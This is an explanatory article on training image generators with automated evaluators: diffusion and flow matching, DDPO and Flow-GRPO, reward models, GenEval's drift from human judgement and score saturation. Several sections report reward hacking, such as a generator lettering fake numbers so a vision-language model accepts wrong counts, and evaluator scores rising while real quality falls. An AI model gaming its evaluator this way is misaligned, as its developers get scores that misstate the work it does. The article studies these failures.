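# AI feedback for image generation: why reward models need upgrading as generators improve

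## How an automated evaluator trains an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what such images generally look like. In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) trace familiar faults, such as wrong counts and colours, to this stage. They occur because the training objective favours likely images and has no term for faithfulness to the prompt.

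Developers add a second stage to correct such faults. The generator produces images, an automated evaluator scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely. An evaluator is any automated system that judges images for training or testing. AI feedback is the training signal that an evaluator provides in place of a person judging each image.

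Large developers now train image generators this way. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a commercial-scale generator against three evaluators, which scored faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. The generator's Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons, rose by 78 points in a text-to-image arena. By the usual Elo formula, the new version should beat the old one in about 61% of comparisons. The training algorithm's only information about which of two pictures is better comes from the evaluators, so their mistakes also affect what the generator learns.

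### From noise to image

Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real pictures little by little, and the network learns to reverse each step, guided by the prompt. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture over some tens of steps. Many systems, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

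Flow matching, the variant behind most recent generators, uses a straight line in place of the gradual corruption. It mixes a picture with a sample of noise:

mixture = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns the velocity along the line between them, which is noise − image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Subtracting half the velocity from the mixture gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original pixel. When the network generates a new picture, there is no original, so it has to estimate the velocity from the noisy mixture, t and the prompt. Its early estimates are vague, so it takes many small steps and corrects its direction at each one.

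### Denoising steps as actions

Reinforcement learning needs actions to reinforce, and it is not obvious what counts as an action for an image generator. Treating the whole picture as one action is impractical because it is too hard to compute the exact probability that a diffusion model would produce that picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) instead treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the evaluator scores the finished picture.

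In a standard sampler, each step draws from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so the step's probability can be computed exactly and quickly. The resulting algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), adjusts the network's parameters to make every step that led to a picture more likely, in proportion to the picture's reward. Black and colleagues first subtract each prompt's average reward, so the steps that led to a below-average picture become less likely.

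Experiments tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with some deliberately simple rewards. One was the size of the image file after compression. Captions rarely mention file size, so a prompt cannot control it. For the same number of calls to the evaluator, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression, an older method that retrains a generator on its own images and gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

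Flow models posed a new difficulty because the starting noise normally determines every later step. With only one possible outcome at each step, the algorithm has no alternatives to compare and the generator tries little that is new. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the path random by adding noise at every step, along with a correcting term that keeps the overall distribution of images at each time t the same as it would be without the added noise. Too little noise slowed learning, and too much spoiled the images so badly that the reward fell to zero.

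Liu and colleagues also found that rough images are good enough for training. They used 10 denoising steps per image during training and the full 40 for normal use. Training ran more than four times as fast and ended at the same reward, since the algorithm depends only on which rough images are better than others.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a method that Liu and colleagues adopted from language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, 24 in their experiments, and the evaluator scores each one. An image's group advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a group of four images scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the steps that produced the two higher-scoring images more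 likely and the steps that produced the other two less likely. A cap limits how much changing a step's probability can improve the training objective in one update. The KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, keeps the generator close to its original state.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.900, 0.902, 0.904 and 0.906 give exactly the same four advantages as the widely spread scores above. The generator therefore learns just as strongly from gaps of two thousandths, whether they reflect real differences in quality or noise in the evaluator. Developers can partly protect against this through their choice of prompts. For the Qwen generator, Xu and colleagues filter training prompts by the range of scores within a group.

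### Three kinds of evaluator

The evaluator in most of this work is a reward model, a network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a single number. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, each of which consists of two images for one prompt and a label saying which is better. The standard objective is the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

Here r is the reward model's score, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the preferred image wins. If the model gives the preferred image 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred image's score relative to the other's. Because the formula uses only differences,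 a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score would not change the loss.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early general-purpose reward model. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt, and the 8,878 usable prompts, all from real users, yielded 136,892 comparison pairs. On prompts held back for testing, the trained model picked the image people had preferred in 65.14% of cases, compared with 54.82% for CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture and a text match. The model's score was close to the rate at which annotators agreed with one another, which was 65.3%. The researchers agreed among themselves 71.2% of the time. This noise in the labels limits how high any reward model can score against them.

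Datasets have since grown much larger. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the output of competing models. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. The researchers built the reward model on a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text as input and produces text.

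Reward models can also learn from ratings of single images. For the Qwen generator, Xu and colleagues also had annotators rate images individually from 1 to 5, and trained a VLM to assign a probability to each of the five grades. The reward is the average grade, weighted by those probabilities. They preferred the images produced with this reward model to those produced with one trained on pairs, and they suggest that a grade carries more information than a choice between two images. Their comparison relies on side-by-side sample images, which are weak evidence for a general rule.

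A VLM can also judge images directly, without training on preferences. The developer writes a question, and the VLM's answer becomes the reward. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes rewards based on simple questions, such as whether an image matches its caption or looks photorealistic. In *Unified Thinker* (2026), the VLM grades consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, each from 0 to 2, and the reward is the mean grade. Ban and colleagues use a language model to break each prompt into a tree of yes/no questions, 182,000 of them for 10,000 prompts. The reward is the share of applicable questions to which a VLM answers yes.

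The quality of an evaluator built on a vision-language model (VLM) depends on the VLM. *PromptEcho* (2026), which takes its reward from a VLM without human annotation, compares two VLM sizes on one generator. Training with an 8-billion-parameter VLM as evaluator gave the generator a net advantage of 18.3 percentage points in win rate on a test of prompt-following. With a 32-billion-parameter VLM and everything else unchanged, the advantage was 26.8 points.

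Detectors and text readers are narrower tools that check one property of an image against a rule. Liu and colleagues used the object detector from GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about counts, colours and positions. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the error divided by the requested number, so an image with three giraffes earns 0.75 when the prompt specified four. For lettering, a text reader compares the words in the image with the words in the prompt, and a ten-character sign with one wrong character earns 0.9.

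Training against these rules raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% and its text accuracy from 59% to 92%. The same detector supplied both the reward and the GenEval test result, though on different prompts, so part of the GenEval rise could reflect quirks of the detector. Those quirks are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the score for 2D object placement on a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, also rose from 0.29 to 0.54. Accuracy on five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%, even though the generator had trained only on counts of two to four. However, a detector cannot judge whether a photograph of four giraffes is a good one.

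Developers combine evaluators. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, describes a generator trained by Flow-GRPO with one reward model for visual quality and another for how well the image matches the text. Ban and colleagues put the evaluators' scores on a common scale before adding them up, and cap an image's preference score at 0 if it fails any of a set of checks, such as one for garbled lettering that the prompt did not call for. A failed check lowers a score of +1.2 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. The generator gets no reward merely for passing the checks. With this combination, the FLUX.2-dev generator gained 69 Elo points in blind voting on Arena.

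### Human labels and AI feedback

Most reward models are automated judges trained on human labels. People judge a fixed collection of images once, and the reward model then predicts how they would judge images that no person has seen. Writers differ on whether training a generator against such a model counts as human or AI feedback. Black and colleagues classed training against the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model fitted to 176,000 human ratings, as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They drew a parallel with AI feedback only when the reward came from a vision-language model (VLM). A broader definition counts both as AI feedback, since no person looks at the images the generator is learning from. This definition also better suits the question of how reward models age, because a collection of human ratings dates from a particular time, just as a VLM does. Human feedback in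 the strict sense requires people to judge the generator's current output while it trains. Such experiments are rare, but *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* includes one.

The VLM reward in DDPO was among the early attempts to train an image generator without new human labels. LLaVA, an open VLM, described what was happening in each image, and a text-similarity measure, BERTScore, compared the description with the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. After training, the images matched the prompts much better, even for combinations the original generator had never produced, such as a dolphin on a bike. They also became cartoonish, although the reward did not explicitly favour that style. Black and colleagues guess that illustrations of animals doing human things may be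 more common than photographs in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second guess is right, the generator was adapting to a weakness of the evaluator as well as learning the task.

*AGFSync* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removed people from every step of the process. GPT-3.5 wrote prompts in 12 categories, and Gemini Pro turned each prompt into questions to which a faithful image would answer yes. The generator made eight images per prompt. Each image received three scores: the share of questions that a question-answering model answered correctly from the image, a CLIP score for how well the image matched the prompt, and a score from an aesthetic model. The overall score weighted these at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The highest- and lowest-scoring of the eight images became a preference pair, and the generator trained on these pairs by direct preference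 optimization, which needs no reinforcement learning.

Across three versions of Stable Diffusion, the trained generators beat the originals in 57.2% of comparisons by CLIP score and 66.7% by aesthetic score. The same two kinds of score were used to choose the training pairs, so the results show that the generators moved towards what the evaluators score highly, but not whether people would like the images as much.

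### The argument for continual updating

An evaluator of any of these kinds reflects the images, labels or questions that went into it, while the generator goes on changing. From this one can build an argument that developers cannot leave their evaluators alone. It has four premises:

1. Generators' outputs change.
2. Evaluators err more on images unlike those they learned from.
3. Training amplifies those errors.
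4. No fixed evaluator, meaning one whose parameters and criteria stay the same while the generator trains, can be made good enough in advance.

Training is meant to change a generator's outputs, but whether evaluators then make more errors is an empirical question. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which several reward models each chose the best image from a batch, for four different generators. The ranking of the existing reward models changed from one generator to the next, and a model near the top on one could be in the middle on another. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on which generator made the images. The test did not order the generators by age or quality, so it does not show whether errors increase as generators improve. The effect also differed among evaluators, since the new reward model that the paper proposes stayed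 at or near the top on all four generators.

There is clearer evidence that training amplifies an evaluator's errors. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that named a number of animals, it learned to write something like the number into the picture, and LLaVA accepted this as correct. One image had "sixx ttutttas" lettered above eight turtles. This is reward hacking, a rise in the evaluator's score without a rise in real quality. Ban and colleagues saw it in a current generator, FLUX.2-dev. When they trained it against a preference reward model alone, the score kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell. This happened both with PickScore, a reward model from 2023, and with their own, which was trained on votes collected up to June 2026. That suggests some of the damage comes from training itself and would remain however often developers updated the evaluator.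 Liu and colleagues, however, report very little reward hacking with a well-tuned KL penalty and no change to the evaluator.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes a method in which the reward model trains alongside the generator and keeps adapting by comparing generated images with high-quality reference images. An evaluator might not need this continual training if its original training images were varied enough to cover whatever a better generator produces. But Lamba and colleagues list changing norms among the field's open problems. Even an evaluator that judged every possible image correctly by today's preferences could go out of date if those preferences changed.

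If all four premises hold, developers must keep updating their evaluators for as long as they keep improving their generators. If one fails, the conclusion is weaker. If a penalty or veto reliably stopped training from amplifying errors, an old evaluator would be imprecise but still usable. An evaluator with wide enough coverage would be expensive to build, but developers would have to build it only once.

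## When generators outgrow the images their evaluators learned from

An evaluator can misjudge a generator's images even before the generator has trained against it. Developers trained the evaluator on the images available at the time, and a newer generator makes different ones. Three failures can follow: loss of coverage, saturation and benchmark drift. Each has its own test, and an evaluator can pass one and fail another.

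An evaluator's coverage is the range of images it learned from and can be expected to judge well. It loses coverage when generators produce images outside this range and its accuracy drops. To test for this, researchers ask people to choose the image they prefer from each pair of newer images, then compare how often the evaluator agrees with them on these pairs and on older ones.

Saturation occurs when scores are so high and close together that real differences in quality are hard to separate from noise. The test for saturation is to compare the typical difference between two images' scores with the error in each score. High scores that are close together don't always mean saturation, because an evaluator could score every image between 0.90 and 0.91 and still rank them all correctly.

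Benchmark drift occurs when the results of a fixed automated test match human judgement less closely as the tested generators change. To detect it, researchers have people judge images from older and newer generators on the same prompts, then check whether the automated results differ more from the human judgements for the newer generators.

### Accuracy on newer images

The best-known reward models of 2023 learned mostly from the output of Stable Diffusion and its variants. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) measured how well these models predict human choices on two sets of preference pairs. The older set, HPDv2, includes no generators beyond Stable Diffusion 2.0. The newer set, HPDv3, adds generators such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, as well as high-quality photographs.

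The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model picked the image that people preferred. PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on human choices. Ma and colleagues built the new reward model, HPSv3, on a vision-language model (VLM) and trained it on both old and new images.

| Reward model | Older pairs (HPDv2) | Newer pairs (HPDv3) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | −15.4 |
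| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | −14.2 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | −18.0 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | −8.5 |

HPSv2's accuracy fell from 33 points above chance (50%) to 15. Gaps in its training data explain only part of the drop, because HPSv3 also did worse on the newer pairs even though its training data included images of the same kind. This suggests that those pairs are harder for any reward model. Noisy labels are an unlikely reason, since annotators agreed with one another more often on HPDv3 (76.5%) than on HPDv2 (59.9%).

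HPDv2 also seems to be an unusually easy set. PickScore was right on 70.5% of the test pairs from its own dataset, and ImageReward was right on 65.1% of the pairs from its own. Their accuracy on the newer pairs was only 4.9 and 6.5 points lower, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which older test is the baseline.

The newer set also includes images from older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and Glide, which dates from 2021. Many of its prompts are captions that a VLM wrote for photographs, and the images generated from them match the photographs' aspect ratios instead of being square. A single accuracy figure for the whole set therefore mixes the effect of newer generators with the effects of photographs, unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar aspect ratios.

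Two versions of HPSv3 that use the same VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, allow a more controlled comparison. The version that Ma and colleagues trained only on HPDv2 was right on 82.3% of the older pairs and 66.6% of the newer ones. Training on the full new collection raised these figures to 85.4% and 76.9%. The extra data therefore added 3.1 points on older images and 10.3 on newer ones, as would be expected if HPDv2 did not cover the newer images well. The full collection is also larger, at about 1.5 million pairs, but size alone should have helped on both sets, not mainly on the newer one.

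Training on newer images did little to improve the accuracy of weaker networks. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the new collection, it reached 63.5% on the newer pairs, slightly below HPSv2, the same kind of network trained on older images. A VLM with 2 billion parameters reached 66.3%. All of these networks had the same training settings, which may have suited the largest one best. Still, the comparison suggests that developers could not have kept a CLIP-based reward model accurate just by training it on newer images.

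Older reward models did better at ranking whole generators than at choosing between individual images. Ma and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 11 generators with a ranking based on human judgement. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.77 for ImageReward, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.94 for HPSv3. Ranking these generators was easier because averaging over thousands of images cancels many individual errors, and because the generators differed widely in quality. The older models were less able to separate generators of similar quality. HPSv2, for example, gave Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev identical scores. Reinforcement learning depends on even finer distinctions, between several images that one generator made for the same prompt.

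### What the spread of scores reveals

*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor to the reward model HPSv3. To motivate it, the paper measures how much HPSv3's scores vary among images for the same prompt, using 500 groups of images from each of two generators. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator familiar from the training data, the average standard deviation within a group was 3.53. On images from Qwen-Image, which HPSv3 had not seen in training, it was 2.79. After retraining on Qwen-Image pairs, the average rose to 5.63 on Qwen-Image but only to 3.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

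*HPSv3++* treats the spread of a reward model's scores as a reliable sign of how well the model covers a kind of image. If it is, developers could detect a loss of coverage without human labels by looking for generators whose images get similar scores. The training objective gives this idea some support. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a smaller gap between two images' scores means the model predicts a more even split in which one people would prefer.

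But an evaluator can be confident and wrong, and a narrow spread of scores can have causes other than poor judgment. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes one good picture and three bad ones for a prompt while Qwen-Image makes four good ones, an accurate evaluator should give Qwen-Image's pictures more similar scores. The same problem affects another of the paper's measurements. The spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as a generator was trained by reinforcement learning, which the paper presents as a loss of discernment. However, the generator's images were also becoming more alike, and any good evaluator would then give them more similar scores.

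The same paper shows that the spread of a reward model's scores can change without changing its accuracy. When the researchers trained the model to spread its scores as widely as possible on unlabelled images, its accuracy on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5% throughout 3,000 training steps. Training it to narrow the spread, however, lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

The other experiment used the finished HPSv3++, which takes the stage of the generator's training as an extra input. Changing this input from the start of training to the end, while keeping the images the same, widened the spread on Qwen-Image from 0.99 to 1.21. The wider spread therefore could not reflect new information about the images.

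On Qwen-Image pairs, the original HPSv3 agreed with human labels on 74.5% of pairs labelled for aesthetic quality and 73.3% of those labelled for faithfulness to the prompt. After the first stage of retraining, which doubled the spread, the figures were 74.7% and 79.8%, so aesthetic accuracy hardly changed. However, the retraining started from a version of HPSv3 on a newer VLM, which had scored only 67.2% and 67.4%. Compared with that version, both kinds of accuracy improved considerably.

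Even these accuracy figures are uncertain, because HPSv3 helped choose the labels used to measure them. The researchers discarded a pair when both HPSv3 and a VLM judge disagreed with the human annotator. This cut the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the faithfulness pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000.

If the test pairs shrank in the same proportion, HPSv3 agreed with only about 53% of the original aesthetic labels and 48% of the original faithfulness labels, roughly what guessing would achieve. If every discarded label was a human mistake, HPSv3's true accuracy would be about 82% on both. The loss of coverage on Qwen-Image could therefore be severe or absent. To find out, researchers would need several human judgements per pair, collected without filtering by the reward model under test.

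### Scores near the ceiling

In *CAST* (2026), Yu and Lu argue that preference reward models have saturated on the strongest open generators. They scored 307,772 images from four of them: Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and Z-Image. The average PickScore for each generator was between 0.887 and 0.907, and the standard deviation was only about 0.04 (a coefficient of variation of 0.045 to 0.048).

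For comparison, Yu and Lu scored the same images using the method from *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that checks each requirement in a prompt separately. The averages ranged from 0.734 to 0.829, and the coefficient of variation ranged from 0.177 to 0.225. Yu and Lu conclude that preference models are ineffective for computing advantages on strong generators.

Close scores alone do not support that conclusion, because group advantages are the same however narrow the spread of scores. Saturation harms training only when the evaluator's errors are large compared with the differences it has to detect.

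Suppose that four images deserve scores of 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and that the evaluator adds an independent random error to each. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, the evaluator almost never misorders neighbouring images. At 0.01, it misorders a given pair of neighbours about 24% of the time, and at 0.05 about 44% of the time, which is little better than chance. With the same standard deviation of 0.05, it would misorder two images that deserve 0.2 and 0.4 only about 0.2% of the time.

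Most reward models give the same image the same score every time, so noise here means any part of the score that does not reflect quality, such as the effect of an irrelevant background detail. Yu and Lu do not measure this noise for PickScore. To avoid a related problem, their method sets an advantage to zero when the scores in a group differ by less than the scorer's numerical resolution.

The coefficient of variation is also a poor measure for this kind of model, because its scores have no fixed zero point. Subtracting 0.8 from every PickScore would raise the coefficient from about 0.045 to about 0.4 without changing any rankings. Yu and Lu do not explain how they scaled PickScore to give it a ceiling. Their figures cover images for many prompts, whereas training compares images for the same prompt. They also did not test a weaker generator, so the study cannot show that scores have moved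 closer together as generators improved.

Yu and Lu also found that, when they paired images for the same prompt, PickScore and the GenEval 2 scorer ranked the two images in the same order only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, depending on the generator. Agreement would be 50% if PickScore's scores were pure noise, but also if both evaluators were accurate and measured unrelated things. PickScore learned which images users like, while GenEval 2 checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers and places. If a prompt asks for four cows, a beautiful picture of three could rightly score higher than a dull picture of four on PickScore and lower on GenEval 2.

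Noise in GenEval 2 could also lower the agreement. FLUX.2-dev already averages at least 0.95 on 18.8% of the GenEval 2 prompts and Qwen-Image-2512 on 11.6%. Among images that meet every requirement, the order of the scores carries little information. Determining whether PickScore is the cause would require human preferences for each pair of images, which the study doesn't have.

PickScore rose steadily when Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev to maximize it, which suggests that it still gave the generator a consistent training signal. The problem was that this signal pushed the generator in the wrong direction.

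Yu and Lu's remedy, CAST, keeps the parts of the score separate. It breaks a prompt such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" into questions about the objects, their numbers, their attributes and their positions. A VLM scores each answer, and CAST computes a group advantage for every question. It then applies each advantage mostly to the part of the image where the VLM's attention falls for that question. If an image has the right bicycles but too many cows, training reinforces the steps that drew the bicycles and discourages those that drew the cows, whereas a single score would combine the success and the failure.

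Training with CAST raised the GenEval 2 score from 83.2 to 86.0 for FLUX.2-dev and from 78.0 to 80.8 for Qwen-Image-2512. Flow-GRPO, using the average of the same answers as a single reward, reached 84.5 and 79.6. On 50 especially hard prompts, CAST's gains were 1.93 and 3.07 times Flow-GRPO's. The same VLM and scoring method produced both the reward and the GenEval 2 scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to that scorer. On Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of overall quality, both generators gained about 0.6 points.

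These results support more detailed rewards, but they do not test whether PickScore had saturated. The preference reward in Yu and Lu's training comparison was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores an image without using the prompt. Training against it lowered FLUX.2-dev's GenEval 2 score by 1.3 points. A reward that does not depend on the prompt would be poorly suited to training prompt-following even if its scores were widely spread.

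Noise also limits how well a benchmark can distinguish two versions of a generator. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a 2026 paper on a method for improving generators through their own corrected images, estimates how much an average benchmark score varies with the random choice of images. With one image per prompt, the standard deviation was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt halved it. These estimates are rough because they come from pairs of runs, but they show why a gain of a point or two can be meaningless.

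### GenEval's gap from human judgement

GenEval is the clearest case of researchers checking an automated test against human judgments years after the test's release. *GenEval* (2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 553 short prompts in six categories, such as "two objects" and "colour", and scores the images automatically.

An object detector trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday things, first finds and outlines the objects in an image. For a counting prompt, the program compares the number of detected objects with the number requested. For a colour prompt, it blanks out the background around the object and uses CLIP to match what is left to a colour name. For a position prompt, it compares the coordinates of the rectangles around two objects, which must not overlap too much.

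Some of these rules fail on correct pictures. If the prompt asks for a suitcase under a table, the suitcase's rectangle will often lie mostly inside the table's, and the program will probably mark the image as wrong. Colours are harder to judge on objects with holes because some of the background shows through. Even so, at the time of release the program's marks matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

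Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged each image, and the majority decided whether it matched the prompt. The study collected 23,226 judgements, including those for a second set of images generated from rewritten prompts. The table gives the results for the original prompts, with the generators roughly in order of release. Its last column is a calculation explained below.

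| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval score expected from a constant 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 79.7 |
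| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 80.2 |

GenEval scored the oldest generator slightly too high and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points too low. Papers that use GenEval usually report gains of two or three points over earlier generators, so a 17.7-point error can easily reverse a ranking. GenEval ranked Gemini third among the eight generators, while people ranked it first.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the marking has become less reliable as generators' images have changed. The growing gap is real, but it could arise without any decline in the detector. Suppose that GenEval has always rejected 15% of correct images and accepted 15% of incorrect ones, close to its error rate at release. If h is the share of images that people judge correct, then

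GenEval score = 0.85h + 0.15(1 − h) = 0.15 + 0.7h

At h = 50%, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is right. As h rises, the evaluator wrongly rejects more correct images and wrongly accepts fewer incorrect ones. A perfect generator would score only 85%. The last column of the table applies this formula to the human scores, and every result is within five points of the GenEval score. Much of the gap between the human and GenEval scores can therefore come from generators improving while the evaluator's error rate stays the same.

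Gemini is the main exception. Its score is 4.8 points below the calculated one, and with 553 images, chance would typically move the score by only about 1.5 points, so the program probably does make more mistakes on Gemini's images. But it does worse than the formula predicts on FLUX.1-dev and slightly better on Bagel and Qwen-Image, which are newer. The error rate seems to depend more on the particular generator than on its age.

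How often developers need to check a test like this depends on whether its errors are constant or vary between generators. If they were constant, a single human study could estimate them, and later scores could be corrected by a formula. For Gemini, that correction would give 86%, still seven points below the human score of 93.1%. Developers need new human labels for each generator if the errors vary. To measure those errors, researchers would have to report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected images separately for every generator, because the two kinds of error can cancel out when only overall scores are compared.

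Looking only at rejected images would be misleading, because the share of rejections that are mistaken grows as generators improve. Under a constant 15% error, about 12% of the images that GenEval rejects from Stable Diffusion 2.1 would in fact be correct. For a generator whose images people judged correct 97% of the time, that share would be about 85%, because there would be so few bad images to reject. Wrongly accepted images matter more when the same detector supplies a training reward, because the generator is rewarded for every faulty image the detector accepts.

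If GenEval's detector had a constant 15% error rate, a perfect generator would score 85%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 95%, well above that ceiling, when Liu and colleagues trained it with the detector as the reward. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to draw objects in a way that suits the detector, such as with clear space between them, though these images may still be perfectly good.

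GenEval's prompts have also become too easy to separate the best generators, however accurately anyone marks the images. Many current systems rewrite a short prompt into a longer description before making the image. With rewritten prompts, human judges gave the four strongest generators in the study scores between 94.8% and 96.7%. If each image is treated as an independent trial, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so even the gap between the lowest and highest could be due to chance. GenEval's own scores for the same four ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%, which partly hides the problem because the generators appear to have more room to improve than they do.

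### A harder benchmark and a different scorer

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement, changes both the prompts and the scoring. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten requirements, and an image counts as correct only if it meets them all. Human judges found that the best generators met 85.3% of individual requirements, but the top one satisfied only 35.8% of whole prompts. These figures are consistent, because a generator that met each requirement independently 85.3% of the time would satisfy about 38% of prompts of these lengths.

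The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a VLM to answer one question per requirement and records the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The ordinary average of these probabilities estimates what share of the requirements the image meets. Their geometric mean estimates whether the image meets all of them, because a single low value lowers it sharply. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43.

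Kamath and colleagues compared Soft-TIFA with VQAScore, which asks the VLM a single question about the whole prompt. Soft-TIFA had a 94.5% chance of scoring a correct image above an incorrect one, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. On generators released after the VLM, VQAScore's results tended to move away from human judgement, while Soft-TIFA's stayed close. They suggest that a change in how images look has less effect on a simple question about one object than on a question about a whole scene. If this holds up, the way developers use a VLM affects how quickly it becomes unreliable for judging newer generators. They don't promise that it will hold up, and they recommend continual audits for GenEval 2 as well.

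The harder prompts may not stay hard for long. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks each image against a list of requirements, then edits it or starts again. With FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the generator, the system raised the average geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% for a single attempt to 71.5%, using about 14 runs of the image model per prompt. The generator did not change, so this is not yet saturation, but a generator could in principle learn through training to produce such images at the first attempt.

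## When training exploits the errors of a fixed evaluator

The failures described so far arise when developers apply an old evaluator to a new generator. Reward hacking can occur without a new generator, because training against a fixed evaluator pushes the generator towards images that the evaluator scores too highly. This can happen even if the evaluator judged the generator's first images accurately.

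Suppose a generator spoils one image in a thousand with a pattern that the evaluator mistakes for fine detail. Anyone who checks the evaluator on a random sample will hardly notice, because it judges the other 999 correctly. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring images more likely, so the rare pattern can become common. The evaluator then loses coverage too, but because training caused the loss here, developers can either improve the evaluator or restrain the generator.

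Reward hacking has a looser and a stricter sense. In the looser sense, the score rises without a matching rise in quality. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter sense, calling a reward hackable only if maximising it can leave the generator worse, by the true standard, than it was before training. If training gave a generator new flaws but still improved it overall, that would count as hacking only in the looser sense.

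### A curve that rises and then falls

The most careful measurements come from research on language models. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against one of the smaller models and used the large model to score its answers at every stage.

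Its score, the "true" reward in this set-up, rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the following formula fitted the true reward well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constant a sets the early gains, and b sets how strongly the evaluator's errors reduce them. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7, and drops to 0.98 by d = 5. It returns to zero near d = 7.4, and beyond that the model is worse than before training.

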